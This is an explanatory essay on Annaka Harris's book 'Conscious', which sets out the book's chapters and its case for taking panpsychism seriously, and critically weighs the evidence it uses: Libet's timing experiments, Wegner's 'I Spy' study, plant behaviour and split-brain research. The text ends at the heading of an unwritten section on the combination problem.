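# Annaka Harris's "Conscious" (2019): argument, structure and reception

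## The book and the question it asks

*Conscious: A Brief Guide to the Fundamental Mystery of the Mind* is a short popular book by the American writer Annaka Harris. Harper, part of HarperCollins, published it on 4 June 2019 at 144 pages, according to Kirkus Reviews (2019). The book is about consciousness, meaning felt experience of any kind, and why any matter has it. Harris argues that people's intuitions about which things are conscious and what consciousness does are unreliable, so she thinks panpsychism (the view that all matter involves consciousness in some form) deserves serious consideration. She does not endorse it. The blog post *Annaka Harris on the fundamental mystery of consciousness* quotes a passage in which she calls herself "split between a brain-based explanation and a panpsychic one".

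Harper meant the book for general readers. In a blurb included in LightSail's e-book listing, *Conscious*, the publisher compares it with *Seven Brief Lessons on Physics* and *Astrophysics for People in a Hurry*, two very short introductions for people with no training in physics. The comparison is fair as to length. The book has 130 numbered pages, with the notes beginning on page 115, according to its library record on LibraryAware. Harris's audiobook narration lasts 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to Audible's *Conscious*.

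Harris is an editor and consultant for science writers, mostly in neuroscience and physics, and not an academic scientist or philosopher. She holds a Bachelor of Fine Arts from New York University, according to Simon & Schuster's *Annaka Harris*. In Audible's *In “Lights On,” Annaka Harris tackles one of the universe’s great mysteries*, an interview about her later audio documentary, she said she had begun this work about 25 years earlier. She had edited and ghostwritten for scientists, coached them for talks, and filled notebooks with questions she never expected to write about. She said *Conscious* took a couple of years to write but had been in the making for about twenty. Her husband is the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris.

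Harris describes herself as an amateur on the subject, according to LWOS Life's *Annaka Harris Gives A Brief Tour to Consciousness*. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, she recalled that when she began the book she was afraid to share her questions with other scientists. She selected experiments done by other people and built her argument on them, which leaves the reader to check whether she reports the findings correctly and whether her conclusions follow from them.

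### How the book is built

LibraryAware lists eight chapters, and the contents page of the Bulgarian translation, *Загадката съзнание* (2025), has the same eight in the same order.

1. "A mystery hiding in plain sight": Harris defines consciousness and explains why its existence is puzzling.
2. "Intuitions and illusions": she asks what evidence of consciousness an observer could detect from outside, and whether our behaviour needs consciousness at all.
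3. "Is consciousness free?": she uses experiments on the timing of decisions to question conscious will, the supposed power of experience itself to start or steer our actions.
4. "Along for the ride": she extends the doubt to desires and preferences, partly through parasites that change their hosts' behaviour, and concludes, in words from The Marginalian's *Consciousness and the Nature of the Universe* (2021), that consciousness seems to be "watching the show, rather than creating or controlling it".
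5. "Who are we?": she argues that the self, the felt sense of being a single, located entity that has the experiences, is an illusion.
6. "Is consciousness everywhere?": she makes the case for taking panpsychism seriously and separates it from beliefs about telepathy and other psychic phenomena.
7. "Beyond panpsychism": she takes up the combination problem, the question how many small consciousnesses could form one larger one, such as a human mind.
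8. "Consciousness and time": she connects the mystery of consciousness with the question whether time really flows.

In the Bulgarian edition, the sixth chapter is the longest, at 24 of about 114 pages, and the first and last are the shortest, at eight each. Panpsychism does not get a chapter until more than halfway through the book. This order matters to the argument. Most people find it absurd that a stone might involve experience, partly because a stone does nothing that looks conscious, and Harris spends chapters 2 to 4 trying to weaken that reason before she raises the possibility.

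### What Harris means by "conscious"

People use the word "conscious" in several ways. In her first chapter, Harris sets aside wakefulness, the sense of selfhood and the capacity for self-reflection. She keeps the definition from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), under which a creature is conscious if "there is something that it is like to be" it.

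The phrase is awkward at first, but an editor's note in the Bulgarian edition explains that someone could know every objective fact about bats and still not know what it is like to be one. A bat is conscious if it has an experience of being a bat. Most people would say that a chair has no experience at all, and Harris means only this difference between having an experience and having none when she writes about consciousness.

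In Harris's account, experience doesn't require being awake or having thoughts about oneself. A dream feels like something even though the dreamer is asleep. Harris told Audible that a snail might feel the ground it moves on and something like hunger without having any thoughts about itself. Carroll pressed her on how a worm could feel pressure without being aware of it. Harris replied that she didn't mean to separate the two. She generally uses "awareness" as another word for felt experience, and treats only awareness of oneself as something additional. She conceded that the word is tricky, since people can also call a computer aware of its audio input without supposing that it feels anything.

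Her version of the definition leaves out part of Nagel's. Maaneli Derakhshani's *Another Thing in This Universe that Cannot Be an Illusion* quotes the original from one of Sam Harris's books. Nagel wrote "if and only if", and he included the words "something that it is like for the organism". The first difference is slight, because Annaka Harris clearly intends a definition. The second matters more because "for the organism" brings in a subject that has the experience, and she later questions whether consciousness needs one.

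Harris also extends Nagel's definition, which is worded for living things, to any piece of matter. She asks whether it is like something to be a dog, a mouse or a worm, but also an oak tree, a bacterium or a grain of sand. Without this extension, she could not state panpsychism in her own terms. The definition makes the question's meaning clear but gives no way to answer it for anything except oneself.

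### The hard problem

Why is there something it is like to be certain collections of matter? The Australian philosopher David Chalmers named this the "hard problem" of consciousness. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2026), the writer Michael Pollan dates it to 1994 and describes it as the question of how to get "from matter to mind". In *A Landscape of Consciousness*, Robert Lawrence Kuhn quotes Chalmers's simpler version, "Why does it feel like something inside?"

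Chalmers contrasted the hard problem with the "easy problems". Harris gives two examples of these, explaining how animals behave and finding out which brain processes give rise to which functions. They are easy only by comparison, and some may take neuroscientists generations to solve. But researchers know that solving one means finding a mechanism and showing that it produces the behavior or function in question.

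Colour vision, which Harris used as an illustration in the Audible interview, shows the difference. Light reaches the retina, the brain processes the resulting signals, and the person can then tell a blue object from a green one and act accordingly. Explaining how each of these steps works is an easy problem. A camera or a computer can also distinguish wavelengths and respond to them, and hardly anyone supposes that it experiences blue. Even if neuroscientists had explained every step in how a person discriminates, reports and remembers blue, they could still ask why the processing comes with an experience of blue at all, which is the hard problem.

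People disagree about whether anything would be left to explain at that point. Someone who thinks that a full account of the functions would also account for the feeling will see only easy problems. Others doubt that the question is useful for science, and the blog post on Harris's book cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth as an example of the view, common among his colleagues, that the field has "moved on" from it. The physical explanation is also incomplete, and Axel Cleeremans, Liad Mudrik and Anil Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, call the biophysical basis of consciousness "a substantial challenge for 21st-century science".

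In *Consciousness Isn't Self-Centered* (2020), an essay for the magazine Nautilus, Harris wrote that the hard problem had survived decades of advances in neuroscience, which had led some scientists to wonder whether they had been thinking about it backward. Its survival is weak evidence that they had. A few decades is not long for a difficult question, and we would also expect slow progress if consciousness depended on brain processes that nobody yet understands.

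### From two hundred cells to a baby

In chapter 1, Harris illustrates the problem mainly with the growth of a human being. She asks the reader to imagine a blastocyst, the embryo a few days after conception, when it has about two hundred cells. We assume, she writes, that there is probably nothing it is like to be this clump of cells. The cells multiply and in time become a baby, whose brain can detect changes in light and recognise the mother's voice even in the womb. A computer can also detect light and recognise voices, but in the baby an experience of light and sound accompanies the processing.

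At some stage between the blastocyst and the baby, experience begins. Harris does not try to say when. Wherever readers' intuition places that moment, they still have to explain how consciousness could begin where there was none before. No new ingredient accounts for the change, since an infant is made of the same kinds of particles as the sun, arranged differently. Harris quotes the philosopher Rebecca Goldstein, who finds it unlike any other known property of matter that "some hunks of matter have an inner life". Harris compares the puzzle to the oldest one in cosmology, how something could appear out of nothing.

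Harris describes the onset of consciousness as sudden, even magical, which may make it sound stranger than it is. A brain grows gradually, and experience might develop gradually too. The problem as she sets it up would remain, because she defines consciousness as either present or absent, and even the faintest experience counts as present. A critic could answer that "conscious" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so there is no first moment to explain. But the critic would then have to explain what a half-present experience could be, which is at least as hard.

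The example also relies on beliefs that Harris goes on to question. It assumes that neither a blastocyst nor a computer feels anything. If a blastocyst does feel something, as panpsychists hold, then its development leads from a very simple kind of experience to a richer one, rather than from no experience to some. In the first chapter Harris states the problem in common-sense terms and says that "at some point along the spectrum" from sand to dogs the answer becomes yes. Later in the book, in a passage quoted in Sloww's *Mystery of the Mind*, she asks "why we should draw a line at all".

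Harris's essay for Nautilus uses the same example, but says that "many" assume the blastocyst probably has no experience, where the book says "we" do. A paragraph later, Harris asks whether consciousness might have been in matter all along. The example cannot settle whether consciousness starts with brains or was always in matter, since nobody can check what, if anything, two hundred cells feel. It does show that someone who ties consciousness to brains must explain how it starts, whereas a panpsychist must explain how the simple experiences of cells or particles become the experience of a baby.

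### Looking out instead of up

Harris bases her approach to readers on a game she played as a child. She had learned that gravity holds us to the earth as it orbits the sun, and that there is no real "up" or "down" in space, yet she still felt that she was down on the ground with the sky above her. So she would lie outside with her arms and legs stretched out, taking in as much of the sky and horizon as she could. She relaxed her muscles and concentrated on being held by gravity to the surface of a giant sphere. After a while she could sense that she was looking out at the sky rather than up.

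She already knew the astronomy, but lying there briefly brought her feeling into line with it. Harris calls this "temporarily silencing a false intuition", and she wants to do the same for consciousness. She first attacks the intuition that consciousness is obvious, or an inevitable result of complex life, by pointing out that nobody can explain why any matter is conscious. She counts this among the facts so contrary to intuition that people must keep reminding themselves of them, such as that matter is mostly empty space and that microscopic organisms cause disease.

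Harris defines an intuition as a powerful sense that something is true, without awareness of the reasons behind it. She thinks intuitions can be useful. A person may feel uneasy about getting into a lift with a stranger because the brain has registered a flushed face or dilated pupils, and the unease may save a life. Evolution shaped many such responses to help us judge danger quickly, and learning and culture shaped others. Intuitions are less reliable in areas evolution could not have prepared us for. Many people drive to the shops without worrying but fear flying, though by Harris's figure someone would have to fly every day for about 55,000 years before being in a fatal crash. The earth also seemed flat until observations of the sky showed otherwise.

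In all of these cases, people could check the intuition against independent evidence. A nervous flier can look up accident statistics, and the young Harris could use astronomy to correct her feeling about the sky. No one has a comparable way to measure which things are conscious. If Harris can show that a familiar intuition about consciousness rests on poor evidence, such as the intuition that plants feel nothing, her readers lose a reason to trust it but do not gain a reason to believe the opposite, because the intuition could still be true.

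## Why behaviour may neither reveal consciousness nor need it

Harris wants readers to question their intuitions about consciousness, but she thinks gut feelings can help with decisions such as which apartment to rent. She cites research suggesting that they are often more reliable than conscious reasoning, though she considers them an obstacle in quantum physics.

Harris tests readers' intuitions about consciousness by asking them to note their first answers to two questions. The first is what evidence of consciousness we can detect from outside a human brain, which we know has experiences. The second is whether consciousness is essential to our behaviour. Most people would probably say that behaviour provides the evidence, and that consciousness is essential because people pull their hands out of a fire when it hurts. These answers support each other, because if pain makes people act as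 they do, their actions are good evidence of pain.

### Experience without behaviour

Jean-Dominique Bauby was editor in chief of the French magazine *Elle* when a stroke left him able to move only his left eyelid. He had locked-in syndrome, in which almost the whole body is paralysed but consciousness remains intact. His carers noticed he was trying to communicate and developed a way for him to spell words by blinking. He wrote a memoir, *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997), in about two hundred thousand blinks. Harris points out that if his eyelid had failed too, he would presumably have been just as conscious but unable to tell anyone.

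Her other example is anaesthesia awareness, in which a general anaesthetic paralyses a patient without making them unconscious. The patient may feel a surgeon taking out an organ but be unable to move or cry out.

Both cases show that someone can have vivid experiences without any outward sign of them. Harris limits this claim to brains. We know about these experiences only through behaviour at other times, when Bauby blinked and surgical patients could describe what they had felt. Bauby also had a human brain and had lived an ordinary conscious life until his stroke, which were strong reasons to think he was conscious even before anyone noticed the blinking. None of this applies to a stone, so although the cases show that stillness is poor evidence against consciousness, they give no reason to suppose that a still object is conscious.

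### Behaviour without experience

Showing that behaviour can occur without experience is harder. Harris starts from the common assumption that people are conscious and plants are not. She accepts that there are good scientific reasons for this assumption, but asks which behaviour supports it. We usually treat reacting to injury and caring for others as signs of consciousness, and she reports that plants do both in complex ways.

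Much of her evidence comes from *What a Plant Knows* by the biologist Daniel Chamovitz. Plants respond to touch, light and heat, sometimes much as animals do. In a passage that readers excerpted in Goodreads' *Conscious Quotes*, Harris writes that Chamovitz found the genes a plant uses to tell light from dark, and that humans have them too. She adds that plants have comparable mechanisms for detecting sounds and scents and for forming memories.

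The shared genes are weaker evidence than they may seem. According to Harris, they help regulate cell division, the growth of nerve fibres and the immune system in animals, but people don't feel their cells divide. Similar responses can also have different mechanisms. Scientific American's *How Plant Intelligence Can Soothe Climate Anxiety* explains that the waves of electrical activity in a plant's veins differ from nerve impulses from an animal's pain receptors, although an anaesthetic can quiet both.

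Plants show that behaviour can occur without experience only if they have no experience, which nobody has established. If plants do feel something when an insect bites them, reacting to injury might be a good sign of consciousness. Harris does show that it is inconsistent to treat a reaction to injury as sufficient evidence of feeling in a dog but ignore it in a tomato plant without giving a further reason. A critic can give one, such as the dog's nervous system, but is then no longer judging by behaviour alone.

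Harris also suggests that an advanced AI might become conscious and have no convincing way of telling us. In 2026, Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be conscious however intelligent it becomes. Fleming (2026) replied in *Unconscious by default?* that they define intelligence so broadly that it includes any ability a researcher could measure, which rules out evidence of consciousness in advance.

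### Binding and the delay in awareness

Harris begins her second question, whether behaviour needs consciousness, with timing. When a tennis player hits a ball, the light, the sound and the impact on the hand reach the brain at different moments, but the player experiences a single event. Harris calls the process that combines these signals binding. It also joins an object's colour, shape and texture, which the brain processes separately. The brain has to wait for the slower signals, so people become conscious of events slightly after they happen. In a passage quoted by Sloww, Harris writes that consciousness is often "the last to know".

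The delay does rule out some roles for consciousness. If a player starts to swing before becoming aware of the ball, the awareness cannot have started the swing. But the awareness could still affect what the player does next. A player who feels a sharp pain in the elbow a fraction of a second late may stop playing, and the delay is no reason to deny that the pain contributed to stopping.

### Brain activity before a decision

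A stronger challenge comes from experiments in which brain activity precedes the feeling of deciding. In the best known, the American neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to watch a clock and move a finger whenever they wanted. Meanwhile, he recorded the readiness potential, a slow electrical change at the scalp that precedes voluntary movement. The participants later recalled what the clock had shown when they first became aware of intending to move.

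Libet (1983), in *Time of conscious intention to act*, found that brain activity began at least several hundred milliseconds before people reported intending to move. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), he put the start of this activity, the readiness potential, at 550 milliseconds before the movement and awareness of the intention at about 200 milliseconds before it. He concluded that the brain begins voluntary acts unconsciously, but that a person can still consciously control them by vetoing them in the time that remains.

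Other researchers have since predicted decisions further in advance. The website Philosophy Break describes a study in which people chose between two buttons while a scanner measured their brain activity. Two brain regions contained information about the choice seven to ten seconds before people were conscious of making it. In another study, researchers used recordings from 256 neurons to predict a decision to move with 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the person was aware of it. Harris concludes from such findings that someone with access to your brain activity could know what you will do before you know it yourself.

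In 2012, the neuroscientist Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered a different explanation of the readiness potential. Brain activity fluctuates all the time. If people have agreed to move at some point but have no reason to choose one moment over another, a random fluctuation may be enough to push the activity over the threshold for movement. Researchers obtain the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity before it. Each recording ends with activity crossing the threshold, so the average shows a gradual build-up towards it. The brain need not have decided anything when the build-up began.

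Schurger's group tested this by having people press a button, sometimes when they wished and sometimes in response to an unpredictable sound. *Free Will and Neuroscience* explains that their model predicted the fastest responses when background activity already happened to be near the threshold. As predicted, the recordings showed a slow build-up before the fast responses. It began well before the sound, even though the person wasn't preparing to move then.

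If the model is right, the decision comes much later than Libet thought. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* puts it roughly 150 milliseconds before the movement, near the time when people report becoming aware of it. Libet's evidence that the brain decides before the person is aware of deciding would then largely disappear. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, wrote only that the potential "may reflect" random fluctuations, and *Probing for intentions* describes its meaning as still contested.

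Schurger's model removes one reason for thinking that conscious intentions come too late to cause movements, but it doesn't show that they do cause them. The model explains the button study less easily, because researchers in that study found activity before the choice and also predicted which button people would press. But brain activity can contain information about a choice without settling it. A slight early preference for the left button would help an observer guess, but the person could still press the one on the right. People also had no reason to prefer either button, so the result may not apply to decisions they think about, such as whether to accept a job.

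### The "I Spy" experiment

Harris also argues that experimenters can produce a false feeling of conscious will. Her main example is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), they proposed that people feel they have willed an action when a thought about it comes just before it, matches it, and is the only obvious cause. They ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and finding that a certain branch moves each time the reader thinks it will. Anyone who saw this would start to feel that they were moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley suggest that people are in the same position with their own arms and legs.

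They tested the idea on 51 students at the University of Virginia. Each student sat opposite someone who appeared to be another participant but was working for the experimenters. Both placed their fingertips on a small board attached to a computer mouse and moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys from the children's book *I Spy*. After about 30 seconds they heard music, the signal to stop the cursor. The student then rated the stop by marking a line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark to a score from 0 to 100.

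The student also heard words through headphones, some of them names of objects in the picture. On four trials the accomplice had secret instructions to force the cursor to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. On the other trials the accomplice let the student choose where to stop.

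On average, students rated the forced stops 52% intended and the free stops 56%. They rated forced stops as more intended when they heard the object's name one or five seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. Wegner and Wheatley also checked whether the students themselves might have been steering towards the named objects. On free trials, hearing an object's name didn't bring their stops significantly closer to it.

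The effect is less dramatic than it sounds in Harris's book, where she quotes Wegner as saying that people "report having done it intentionally". A score of 52% is near the middle of the scale. Even when students could stop where they liked, they rated their stops only 56% intended, so the ratings may reflect uncertainty about who caused the stops. The effect of timing was statistically significant, but the accomplice couldn't always force a stop in the right place, which left only 27 to 40 usable responses at each interval, and only eight students had usable responses at all four.

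Reimer points out another problem in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*. Two people were moving the mouse together, each pushing and responding to the other's pushes, so a student might have misjudged how much their hand contributed to the stop without having any view about whether a thought had caused it. In the same way, someone helping to carry a sofa can misjudge their share of the lifting. But Reimer also rejects the usual picture of conscious will, in which a thought comes first and causes the action, because he thinks willing an action is inseparable from performing it.

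Wegner and Wheatley have other evidence that people can act without the feeling of will. Some people with alien hand syndrome, a neurological condition, find that one of their hands acts as though it had its own intentions. One patient's left hand grabbed nearby objects and pulled at her clothes. People may also have the feeling of will when somebody else has acted. Wegner later concluded that the feeling shows that we think we caused an action, not how the action came about.

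That conclusion is compatible with conscious thoughts sometimes causing actions, just as people who sometimes see mirages also see real lakes. Wegner and Wheatley accept that the apparent and real causes of an action probably match some of the time, and that the experience of will can be evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that the mind is causing an action. They still believe that the real causes of behaviour are unconscious, but "I Spy" alone cannot establish this.

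### Parasites and the origin of desires

Harris next questions whether people control their desires. Her main example is *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that can infect any warm-blooded animal but can reproduce sexually only in a cat's intestines. It often infects rats, which normally fear cats. Infected rats lose this fear and often approach cats, which helps the parasite get into a cat. Scientists don't fully understand how this happens, but the parasite forms cysts in the brain and raises levels of dopamine, a chemical involved in desire and fear. Harris thinks it more likely that the rat's desires change than that it feels forced towards the cat.

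Harris's other examples include a horsehair worm that makes a cricket jump into water, where the worm mates, and a parasitic wasp whose larva makes a spider spin a web that suits the larva's cocoon. She adds that in children, the immune response to a streptococcal infection may mistakenly attack the brain and cause compulsive behaviour and tics.

Harris writes that *Toxoplasma* can also change human behaviour and that many researchers suspect it triggers schizophrenia in some people. Her evidence, from the science journalist Kathleen McAuliffe, is that infected neurons made 3.5 times more dopamine and that people with schizophrenia are two to three times more likely to have antibodies to the parasite. These figures don't show that the parasite changes what people do. More dopamine in infected cells is not a change in behaviour, and the antibody figure is a correlation, which might arise because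 how or where people with schizophrenia live makes them more likely to catch the parasite.

Harris's argument doesn't depend on *Toxoplasma* affecting humans, because more ordinary things clearly change what people want. According to The Marginalian, she describes large changes in her own preferences, habits and temperament during pregnancy. Such cases are good evidence that people don't choose all of their desires. But a desire can have a cause outside someone's control and still affect what they do. In Harris's account, the parasite changes the rat's behaviour by changing its fears and desires. If the rat feels fear, the loss of that feeling may be part of why it approaches the cat.

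### Is consciousness "along for the ride"?

Harris concludes that consciousness seems to be "along for the ride", and that in theory few if any of our behaviours need it. Philosophers call the strongest version of this idea epiphenomenalism, the view that brain processes cause experiences but experiences cause nothing.

Part of Harris's argument concerns free will. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, she describes how the meditation teacher Joseph Goldstein said he couldn't work out what a will free from cause and effect would be. She also says that her brain, with its history and surroundings, decided to write the book, while her consciousness witnessed the decision. But even if Goldstein is right that every decision has earlier causes, conscious experience could be one of them. For example, the pain of a headache could cause someone to take aspirin even if nobody has free will.

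Her claim that behaviour doesn't need consciousness has a similar gap. Engineers can build a machine that moves away from heat without, as far as anyone knows, feeling pain. This shows that avoiding heat doesn't require pain, but a person may still avoid heat because of pain.

A thought experiment supports Harris's conclusion better than the actual experiments do. Suppose neuroscientists could explain every movement of a person's body by earlier physical events in the brain. Experience would then seem to play no part in causing those movements. This argument is strong if experience is something additional to brain processes. But if an experience is a brain process, it has whatever effects that process has. Experience would also have effects if, as some panpsychists argue, it is the intrinsic nature of matter, meaning what matter is in itself. Whether consciousness has effects therefore depends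 partly on the hard problem of what consciousness is.

### Harris's exception

Harris herself describes a case where consciousness seems to have an effect. When she thinks or talks about the mystery of consciousness, she is referring to the experience itself. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian, she writes that it seems "highly unlikely" that she would do this without having the experience. She infers that there is "a feedback loop of sorts", in which consciousness affects the brain's processing.

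The point is strong because, if experience had no effects, it would play no part in causing people to write books about it. Harris would have written the same sentences if she had felt nothing, and their truth would be a coincidence. An epiphenomenalist can reply that one brain process causes both the experience and the sentences, so the two reliably go together. But the experience would still contribute nothing to the sentences about it, which is very hard to believe.

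The exception is hard to limit to conversations about philosophy. A patient who tells a doctor that a pain is sharp rather than dull is also talking about what an experience is like. So is someone who orders a dish again because they remember enjoying it. Harris accepts that engineers could program a robot to report "seeing yellow" when it detects certain wavelengths, so she could say that simple reports don't need experience but puzzlement about experience does. But engineers could also program a robot to express puzzlement. Language models trained on human text can already write fluently about inner experience, so the words alone don't show that their producer feels anything. If Harris's exception is convincing, it is because we know in our own case that we are talking about something we feel, and we know this about pain as well.

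The general claim therefore fails in its strongest form. If consciousness can affect the brain when someone wonders about it, then experience can influence physical events, and Harris needs a further reason to think that it doesn't do so when someone is in pain or afraid. She can still defend the weaker claim that people do many things without consciously starting them and that their sense of having caused an action is sometimes wrong.

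Harris needs only the weaker claim for part of her next step. She says that if we see our own consciousness as "along for the ride", we can more easily imagine that other systems have it too. Even if human experience does affect human behaviour, a simpler experience in a plant or a stone might have no effect that anyone could recognise. The behaviour of the plant or stone would then give us no evidence for or against the experience.

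## From the illusion of the self to consciousness in all matter

Harris first asks who or what has experiences in a human being, and then whether a stone could have them. Most people feel that they are somewhere behind their eyes, taking in sights and sounds and thinking thoughts. Harris calls this self an illusion, and she later uses that claim to defend panpsychism against its best-known objection.

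### What Harris means by an illusory self

In her Nautilus essay, Harris separates two senses of "self". The autobiographical self is the story of who she is, which includes her name, her two daughters and her ability to swim well. Someone with amnesia can lose that story and still say "I don't know who I am". The "I" in that sentence is the deeper self, the one she calls an illusion.

Harris thinks binding helps produce the feeling of being a self. Without binding, she suggests in a passage quoted by Sloww, people might not feel like selves at all and would have only "a flow of experiences" in one place. Harris, who has volunteered as a meditation teacher for children since 2005, says that she and many others have experienced something like this while meditating. They still had the usual sights, sounds and thoughts, but no sense of being someone who received them.

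Brain research fits these reports. The default mode network, a group of brain regions that scientists think contributes to the sense of self, is less active during meditation. LSD, ketamine and psilocybin also quiet a circuit within it. Harris quotes the writer Michael Pollan, who reports that the more sharply blood flow and oxygen use fell in this network, the more likely volunteers were to say they had lost their sense of self. The sense of where the body ends can also change. In the rubber-hand illusion, a person watches an experimenter stroke a rubber hand while their own hidden hand is stroked in the same way, and the rubber hand starts to feel like theirs.

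This is good evidence that experience can continue when the feeling of being a self stops. It doesn't show that the feeling was false, since brain damage can stop someone seeing a chair that is there. Harris makes a better argument in her later Nautilus essay, *What Is Time?*, where she compares the self to an ocean wave. The brain's activity changes constantly, and no fixed thing inside it lasts from one moment to the next. If "self" means an unchanging centre, there probably isn't one. But "I" can also mean a whole person with a body and a history, and losing the feeling of a centre while meditating is no reason to doubt that this person exists.

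### Two points of view in one brain

Harris also uses research on split-brain patients. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Afterwards, a patient's hands may work against each other. Harris describes patients who buttoned a shirt with one hand while unbuttoning it with the other, or hugged a spouse with one arm and pushed them away with the other. The hemispheres can also give different answers to the same question. She concludes that two conscious points of view can exist in one brain, and that such a patient probably feels "more like two conjoined twins than like a single person".

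The neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux found that the left hemisphere, which usually controls speech, invents reasons for what the right hemisphere does. They called this "the interpreter". If experimenters give the instruction "Take a walk" only to a split-brain patient's right hemisphere, the patient stands up and starts walking. When they ask why, he may say he is getting a drink. Harris thinks he believes this, and she counts it as more evidence that the feeling of conscious will can be an illusion. But the patient's speaking hemisphere has no access to the real reason, so the experiment doesn't show how often people with intact brains are wrong about their own reasons.

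The psychologist Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) challenged the idea that the surgery produces two minds. If each hemisphere had its own consciousness, patients should be able to report objects on their left only with the left hand, and objects on their right only with the right hand or in words. The two patients they tested could report whether and where an object had appeared anywhere in view, in words or with either hand. But they could not compare an object on the left with one on the right. Pinto's group concluded that the surgery had divided perception but not consciousness.

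The study had only two patients, and its result has other possible explanations. Some nerve pathways still connect the hemispheres after the operation, and one hemisphere might pick up cues from movements that the other starts. Still, the study came out two years before *Conscious*, and Harris presents the older interpretation without mentioning it. Her notes on split brains, which Hindawi reprints in English with its Arabic translation, cite works from 1998, 2004 and 2009. Her later argument depends only on the finding that surgery can separate some of the contents of experience, which Pinto's patients also showed, and not on there being two minds in one head.

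### The case for taking panpsychism seriously

Harris's case has four main steps.

1. Nobody has found a feature that clearly divides conscious from non-conscious matter.
2. Calling consciousness "emergent" doesn't explain it, because emergence concerns how matter behaves as seen from outside.
3. Physicists describe what matter does, not what it is in itself. The one thing anybody knows about matter's intrinsic nature is that some matter, such as a living brain, has experience.
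4. It is simpler to suppose that all matter has the same kind of intrinsic nature than that there are two kinds. If so, all matter involves experience in some form.

The first step is true of matter in general, but in people, researchers can tell some conscious states from unconscious ones. Harris's sixth chapter refers to "zap and zip", a test that sends a magnetic pulse into the brain and measures how complex the response is. The response is more complex in people who are awake or dreaming than in people who are deeply asleep. Scientists could check the test only against people's later reports of their experience, so it can't settle whether a plant feels anything. The lack of a known dividing line also doesn't mean that there isn't one.

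In the second step, Harris uses ant colonies, snowflakes and waves as examples of emergence. No single water molecule is a wave, but someone who knew enough about the molecules could work out that waves would form. Chalmers calls this weak emergence. In strong emergence, nobody could deduce the new property even from complete knowledge of the parts. Harris argues that consciousness would have to be the strong kind, since we couldn't tell from a complete account of how neurons behave whether there is something it is like to be them. In the Nautilus essay she quotes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who thought strong emergence contrary to the scientific habit of explaining complex things by simple ones. Anyone who thinks a full account of the brain's functions would also explain experience will reject this step, and the argument contains no independent reason for them to accept it.

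The last two steps follow the British philosopher Philip Goff, whom Harris quotes. These steps generalise from a very small sample, because brains are a tiny part of the universe's matter and have an unusual structure. The appeal to simplicity also depends on the second step. If physical processes can explain consciousness, a theory that adds experience to every electron is needlessly complicated.

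Harris adds in a note that even if consciousness evolved because it helped animals survive, she finds it unlikely that a physical system could develop something so "un-material-like" unless consciousness had been there all along. This is one of the weaker parts of her case, because it relies on how strange consciousness seems, and she has spent several chapters warning readers not to trust such impressions.

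### What she denies

In the Nautilus essay, Harris writes that the matter in a rock might involve some experience, but that the rock probably has no single point of view, let alone thoughts or intentions. She sees no more reason to look for a "rock consciousness" than for the consciousness of a rock together with the five blades of grass touching it.

She also denies that panpsychism supports psychic phenomena. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian, she says it lends no credence to a neighbour's belief that she can "communicate telepathically with her ficus tree". It also should not encourage anyone who thinks the universe has a plan for them. In her notes she disagrees with Goff's suggestion that the universe as a whole is conscious and aware of the consequences of its actions, an idea he had since reconsidered.

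Her conclusion about panpsychism is cautious. The blog post *Annaka Harris on the fundamental mystery of consciousness* quotes her as "still currently split" between the two explanations and "not convinced that panpsychism offers the correct answer". She is convinced only that it is a "valid category of possible solutions". She accepts that scientists might one day discover that consciousness exists only in brains, but she finds it hard to see how they could be certain.

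### Is all matter "a bit alive"?

The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell parodied this kind of reasoning in a post criticising Goff, which the biologist Jerry Coyne quotes on his blog Why Evolution Is True. In Mitchell's parody, we don't understand the intrinsic nature of matter and some matter is alive, so the simplest conclusion is that all matter is "a bit alive". He thinks that this is absurd and that the argument for panpsychism must therefore be faulty too. In his view, life and consciousness both come from how complex systems are organised, and their parts need not be alive or conscious.

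Harris's point about emergence provides an answer to the comparison with life, although she doesn't use life as an example in that passage. Living things grow, reproduce and turn food into energy, and anyone can observe these processes from outside. Once biologists have explained them, they have explained what it is to be alive. But an observer can watch everything a brain does without seeing what the person feels. Goff makes the same reply in *Putting Consciousness First* (2021), his response to a collection of essays about his work.

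The answer defeats the parody for readers who accept the hard problem. It is less effective against Mitchell's other complaint, that panpsychism predicts nothing and doesn't explain why any experience feels as it does. Goff accepts that nobody can test panpsychism, but says the same of materialism, the view that physical processes fully explain consciousness. Both views are meant to explain why brain activity and experience go together, and experiments can only find more cases in which they do. If he is right, the lack of a test is no reason to prefer either view.

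### Whether experience could then have effects

If experience is matter's intrinsic nature, consciousness could have a causal role, which fits poorly with Harris's claim that it is "along for the ride". In Goff's version, properties such as mass and electric charge are forms of consciousness, and physicists describe what those forms do. He compares doing physics to playing chess without knowing what the pieces are made of. An electron moves in an electric field because of its charge, so if its charge is a form of experience, experience makes it move. Goff's view changes neither the equations nor anything physicists observe.

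Even if particles' experiences have effects, human experience wouldn't automatically have them too. Chalmers explains in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism* that human experience would get its causal power from the particles' experiences only if it consisted of them. A crowd can push down a fence because its push consists of its members' pushes. If a person's pain were something added to the experiences of the particles in the brain, the particles would already account for every movement and the pain would have nothing left to cause. Panpsychists therefore have a strong reason to want small experiences to add up to large ones.

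### The combination problem

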